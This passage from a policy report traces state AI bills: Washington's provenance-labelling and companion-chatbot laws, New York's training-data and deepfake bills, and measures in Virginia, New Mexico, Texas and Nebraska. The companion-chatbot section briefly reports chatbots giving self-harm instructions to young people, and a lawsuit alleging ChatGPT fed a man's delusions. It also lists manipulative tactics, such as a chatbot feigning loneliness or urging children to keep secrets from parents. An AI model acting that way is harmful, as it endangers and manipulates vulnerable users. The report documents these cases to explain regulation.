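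FIRE also makes the practical objection that fraudsters will use tools that add no label, and viewers who have learned to expect labels may then mistake an unlabelled fake for a real photograph. Business witnesses in the House similarly warned that removable watermarks would give people a false sense of security. These objections are a good reason not to treat a missing label as proof of anything, but a weaker reason to have no labels, since many misleading images come from people who do not try to hide the images' origin.

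Harris's main technical objection in January was that "there’s no single reliable way today to detect AI content across formats". This is a serious problem for a tool that must judge any file from any source, but HB 1170 required each provider's tool to recognise only content from that provider's own system. Supporters told the Senate committee that developers already had the necessary tools and that some had begun to implement California's law. Opponents answered that California was still working through technical uncertainties. The enacted law omits the tool requirement and accepts existing standards, which largely avoids the dispute.

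Jaisimha testified for the bill in both chambers, and Wimmer joined him at the Senate's February hearing. Neither spoke at the Ways and Means hearing a week later. The coalition claimed in January 2025 that it had helped shape the bill, so the claim refers to the early version. The Senate met the trade groups' main objections, and theirs is the best-documented influence on the final text.

### HB 2225 on companion chatbots

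Representative Lisa Callan, a Democrat from Issaquah, introduced HB 2225 at Ferguson's request, with 30 co-sponsors. The bill responded to cases of young people discussing self-harm with chatbots, some of which reportedly told them how to kill themselves. Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* that Ferguson had also requested HB 1170, but the legislature's documents record a governor's request only for HB 2225.

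The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. From 1 January 2027 its operator must:

- tell users that it is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours;
- take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human;
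- maintain a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm, including eating disorders, and refer users to crisis services;
- publish that protocol and the number of crisis referrals in the previous year.

If an operator knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors, the reminder must appear every hour. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and "manipulative engagement techniques". Under the law, these techniques include pretending to be lonely when a child wants to stop talking and encouraging the child to keep secrets from parents.

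Pincus, the privacy newsletter writer, wanted to extend the ban on manipulation to adults. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he cited the case of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT, according to a lawsuit, fed his delusions about her. Another witness suggested putting protections for adults in a separate bill, because President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws. Pincus replied in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, about the Senate version of the bill, that most experts thought the order's moratorium had no legal force. The legislature kept the ban limited to minors.

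The final bill did close a loophole he had identified. The original definition covered only chatbots that asked unprompted personal questions, so a developer could have avoided the law by having its chatbot make leading statements instead. The final definition drops that condition. But the original bill would have required operators to prohibit manipulative techniques outright, while the final one requires only "reasonable measures" against them. A House draft also required a notice that the chatbot is not a healthcare professional. KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law* describes that notice as part of the law, but the text that passed does not contain it.

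Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warn in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* that the wider definition could cover many ordinary chatbots that recognise returning users. Customer-service bots are exempt unless they sustain a relationship and produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses", a phrase the law does not define. A shop's chatbot that remembers a customer's shoe size should be exempt, but it might lose the exemption if it also asks about her sick dog.

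This uncertainty matters more than it would under HB 1170, because both individuals and the attorney general can sue under HB 2225. Harris said in January that this would expose companies to "sweeping liability". After the bill passed, the Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked Ferguson to veto part of it, arguing that private lawsuits were a poor way to define the standards and would leave companies acting in good faith unsure how to comply. Ferguson signed the bill unchanged. Pinto and Nalaschi point out that the law sets no fixed damages and that its enforcement clause follows Washington's My Health My Data Act, a privacy law that many people expected to produce many lawsuits but that had not done so by March 2026.

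HB 2225 had broader support than HB 1170. The Senate passed it 43 to 5 on 6 March, and the House gave final approval 74 to 21 on 11 March. The retailers were neutral after working with Callan and the governor's office to exclude routine shopping chatbots from the bill.

Jaisimha testified for the bill in the House, according to Pincus, and told a Senate committee that parts of the companion bill were confusing. KIRO 7 reported that the coalition provided "policy and technical expertise" as both HB 1170 and HB 2225 went through the legislature, but did not identify any provision that came from the coalition. The coalition had its own model chatbot bill, but no known document shows that Callan or the governor's office used it as a basis for drafting. The Washington State Standard describes HB 2225 as partly modelled on a California law.

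## Bills in New York, Virginia, New Mexico, Texas and Nebraska

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a training-data disclosure bill modelled closely on AB 2013, something Washington's legislature had twice failed to do. Governor Kathy Hochul had taken no known action on it by 6 December. Among the other four states, Texas and Nebraska enacted bills that the coalition had supported in some form, but neither state required developers to publish anything about their training data.

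### New York's training-data bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, A6578, on 6 March 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, filed the Senate version, S6955, three weeks later. The Assembly passed the bill on 10 June 2025, but the Senate did not vote on it before the session ended. The technology industry lobbied against the bill, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York*.

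The bill returned to the Assembly in January 2026, and Bores amended it twice. FastDemocracy's *A 6578* shows that the Assembly passed the amended version on 5 May and the Senate on 4 June. The vote was 137 to 1 in the Assembly and 53 to 7 in the Senate, according to the *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) by O'Donnell Solutions, a consultancy.

The listed history of New York's bill shows no stop at a fiscal committee in either chamber, the stage where both of Washington's bills stalled. New York's bill creates no penalty and gives no agency new duties, which probably made it easier to pass but may also make the law easier to ignore.

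The final text, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial intelligence training data transparency act* (2025), repeats AB 2013's twelve items in the same order. It also reaches back to 2022 and treats fine-tuning the same way, so the gardening company could post its California summary for New Yorkers almost unchanged. The first deadline is 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

New York's bill omits California's exemption for systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity. A firm selling a generative tool that tests customers' fraud defences might therefore have to publish a summary in New York that it can withhold in California. The bill also has no trade-secret clause, although Washington's HB 2503 had one by 2026.

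The bill also refers to a "model or service" where California's law refers to a system or service. That partly meets the objection Ryan Harkins of Microsoft raised in Washington, because the company that trains a model clearly must provide a summary for it. It is less clear what a company must disclose when it builds a service on someone else's model. Its documentation must describe the data "used by the developer" for training, which suggests only the data it added itself. But the summary must cover the datasets used in developing the service, which could include all the data used to train the licensed model.

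The state attorney general would probably enforce the law under a general New York statute that allows her to sue businesses for repeated illegal acts. She could easily sue a developer that published nothing, but one that published a vague summary could argue, as in California, that the law requires only a "high-level summary".

### What Bores took out

A second part of the bill as introduced covered employees' data. It would have required an organisation that built a generative model substantially from its own workers' data to tell each of those workers what the model was for, what types of data it used and whether that data included personal information. The requirement would have applied even if the model never became public.

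The original bill would have required a call centre that trained an internal assistant on recordings of its agents' calls to notify every agent whose calls it used. Under the final bill, the call centre would not have to notify them, because the public cannot use the assistant. The versions on New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6578B* (2025) page show that the employee section remained after the January amendment but was removed in February. Its removal is a considerable loss because it was the only part of the bill that would have told particular people that a developer had used their data.

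Another change strengthened the bill by removing the word "self-supervised" from the final text. The original covered only self-supervised models, which learn by predicting parts of unlabelled data. Developers usually train chatbots further on human feedback, so a developer might have argued that its finished model fell outside the definition.

### Hochul's decision

A mid-November copy of the New York State Senate page still listed the bill as "Passed Senate & Assembly". Such delays are common in New York. The legislature sends bills to the governor in batches over several months, and 388 of the 759 bills passed in 2026 were still waiting on 4 November, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement from the consumer and good-government group NYPIRG.

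Hochul has 30 days to act on a bill that reaches her outside the legislative session. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that a bill she has not acted on by the end of the year fails through a pocket veto. If she signs A6578 in the last week of December, developers will have only days before the first deadline. Those that already comply with California's law could meet it, but a company that serves New York and not California would have a harder time.

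She could also sign it on condition that legislators change it. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she negotiated such deals, called chapter amendments, on at least five of the 61 bills she decided in the second half of November. She did the same in 2025 with the RAISE Act, Bores's safety bill for the most advanced AI models. The amendments brought that act largely into line with California's law on the same subject, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A6578 starts much closer to its California model, so there is less to negotiate. The obvious candidates for amendment are the missing security exemption and the January deadline.

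One of the bills Hochul vetoed in November would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers might be wrong. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she objected to a single rule for all systems "regardless of context" and thought it might violate free-speech protections when applied to artistic work. That bill had also passed almost unanimously, so A6578's large majorities don't guarantee a signature. But her objections don't apply well to A6578, because a summary on a developer's website does not interrupt a story or a song, and Judge Bernal has already treated such summaries as commercial speech in the xAI case.

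If New York's governor signs the bill, it would matter to the wider campaign because the state is in the Second Circuit. A Ninth Circuit ruling striking down AB 2013 would not bind courts hearing a challenge to New York's law, although they would certainly read it.

### The Stop Deepfakes Act

Gounardes and Bores also sponsored the Stop Deepfakes Act (S6954 in the Senate, A6540 in the Assembly). The Senate first passed it on 12 June 2025, and it reached the Assembly's calendar five days later, according to Open States, a legislative tracking site. It got no further that year. In 2026 the Senate passed it 60 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 141 to 0, according to O'Donnell Solutions. Hochul had taken no known action on this bill either by 6 December.

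The final text of the New York State Senate's *Stop deepfakes act* (2025) requires providers to attach provenance data to images, video and audio that their systems generate or materially modify. The data must identify the provider, show when the provider's system applied it and, where feasible, mark which parts of the file AI generated. Standard editing is exempt. The bill sets no minimum number of users, so it would apply to small image generators as well as large ones.

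The bill also bars social media sites, search engines and large public messaging and file-sharing services from stripping provenance data, and requires them to display it clearly. Washington's HB 1170 places no such duties on them. If the neighbour who doubted the photograph of a flooded street saw it on a social media site in New York, the site would have to show her that AI made it, provided the data had survived. She would not need to find a tool or guess which company's generator had made the image.

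Websites that host AI models for download also may not offer an image generator if they know that its provider does not attach the data. This rule is meant to address the objection that forgers will choose tools without labels. It would make such tools harder to find in the usual places, but someone who already has a copy could keep using it.

In his statement after the June vote, *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate* (2026), Gounardes called the bill "light-touch" and listed three requirements: providers attach the data, platforms preserve it and state agencies attach it where practicable. He said the data would allow a visible icon or tag. The bill's text also requires platforms to show the information, which is likely to be the most expensive part for them.

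The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The bill does not define what counts as one violation. If each unlabelled image counted, a thousand of them could cost a provider $25 million. The duties would begin 180 days after Hochul signed the bill, or in late June 2027 if she signed on the last day of December. The provider's labelling duty would apply only to systems created or modified after the duties began.

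Hochul's objection to the accuracy warnings threatens this bill more than A6578. The labelling duty covers satire and art as well as attempted fraud, and the platform's notice would appear beside the work. However, the notice would state a fact about how the file was made, whereas the vetoed bill would have put the same accuracy warning on every answer.

The coalition's part in New York looks small. After the 2025 session, the Transparency Coalition's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* listed the Stop Deepfakes Act among the bills it "has been watching". There is no known record of the coalition drafting or testifying for either bill. A6578 clearly borrows wording from the California statute, but Bores could have done that without the coalition's help.

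### Virginia

The coalition claimed to be working with legislators in Virginia and other states. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored the Virginia bills closest to its aims. HB 2250 would have let people opt out of having their data used to train AI, and HB 2121 dealt with provenance data for AI-generated content. Legislators sent both for study instead of passing them.

An opt-out would have let the forum member keep her posts out of a model, which AB 2013 does not let her do. She could have refused before training began, which would also have avoided the main weakness of the coalition's deletion request.

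Maldonado's HB 2094 got further. Both chambers passed it in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. The bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It defined high-risk systems as those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care.

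In his veto message, Youngkin argued that the bill would cost Virginia jobs and investment. He said its rigid framework could not keep up with the technology and would burden start-ups most, because they have no large compliance departments. He also argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because rejected applicants who do not know that software scored their applications have little reason to suspect a violation. The cost to small firms was a more serious objection. The Democrats' narrow majorities fell far short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

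### New Mexico

Representative Christine Chandler's HB 60 in New Mexico took a similar approach to AI systems that influence important decisions about people. The coalition's role is better documented there than in Virginia because Wimmer testified for the bill. A House committee approved it five to one.

The bill lapsed when the legislature adjourned on 22 March 2025 without a vote in the full House. Chandler had persuaded a small group of colleagues in committee, but their vote is poor evidence of how the whole chamber would have voted.

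### Texas

In Texas, the coalition endorsed provisions of HB 1709, a long bill on high-risk AI that Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed in December 2024. The bill required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination, and it required deployers to assess their systems' impact. It also required developers of generative AI to keep detailed records of their training data, a requirement close to the coalition's first cause.

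Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which dropped the general duty of care, the impact assessments and the record-keeping duty. HB 149 instead prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

If a hiring tool rejected older applicants twice as often as younger ones, the employer using it would have had to look for that pattern and act on it under HB 1709. Under HB 149, the attorney general must show that someone intended the discrimination, and the law specifies that unequal results are not enough to prove intent. An employer that never checks is therefore at less legal risk than it would have been under HB 1709.

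HB 149 keeps some training-data disclosure. When the attorney general investigates a complaint, he can demand a high-level description of the data used to train the system. The public does not see this description, so it does not help customers compare products or writers check for their own work. It could still help investigators, who, unlike readers of a web page, can ask follow-up questions.

### Nebraska and Illinois

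The coalition had its best results in Nebraska, where it supported four child safety bills that it did not write. Governor Jim Pillen had requested all four. The most important for the coalition's purposes was Senator Carolyn Bosn's LB 504, the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which Pillen signed in May 2025. The act requires online services to give children tools to limit features that keep them scrolling, including personalised recommendations. The state attorney general enforces it.

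Nebraska's governor also signed Senator Tanya Storer's LB 383, which requires parental consent for children's social media accounts. Senator Brian Hardin's LB 172, the only one of the four bills mainly about AI, targeted AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and legislators added its main provisions to LB 383. The fourth bill, Senator Rita Sanders's LB 140, restricts phones in schools and also became law. The governor backed all four bills, so the coalition's support is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

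The coalition also gave input on SB 315 in Illinois, a looser role than drafting a bill.

### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to discourage states from regulating AI. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the threat comes from lawsuits, lost funds and any later act of Congress.

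The defeats in Virginia and New Mexico and the rewriting in Texas came months before the order, so it did not cause them. The order bears most directly on New York. It singles out laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. Both provisions could easily apply to New York's A6578. Nebraska's laws are less exposed because the order's proposal for Congress to override state laws excludes those on child safety.

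So far the order has not stopped New York from advancing AI bills. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and legislators passed A6578 and the Stop Deepfakes Act six months later with almost no opposition.

| State | Bill | Sponsor | The coalition's documented role | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A6578/S6955, training data | Bores, Gounardes | None known | Passed both chambers; no known action by Hochul |
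| New York | S6954/A6540, Stop Deepfakes Act | Gounardes, Bores | Watched the bill | Passed both chambers; no known action by Hochul |
| Virginia | HB 2250, training opt-out; HB 2121, provenance | Maldonado | General claim to be working with Virginia legislators | Sent for study |
| Virginia | HB 2094, high-risk AI | Maldonado | Same general claim | Vetoed March 2025 |
| New Mexico | HB 60, high-risk AI | Chandler | Wimmer testified for it | Passed a committee 5–1; no floor vote |
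| Texas | HB 1709, rewritten as HB 149 | Capriglione | Endorsed provisions of HB 1709 | HB 149 signed June 2025 |
| Nebraska | LB 504, online design for children | Bosn | Supported | Signed May 2025 |
| Nebraska | LB 383, social media consent | Storer | Supported | Signed May 2025 |
| Nebraska | LB 172, AI-generated abuse material | Hardin | Supported | Main provisions enacted in LB 383 |
| Nebraska | LB 140, phones in schools | Sanders | Supported | Enacted 2025 |
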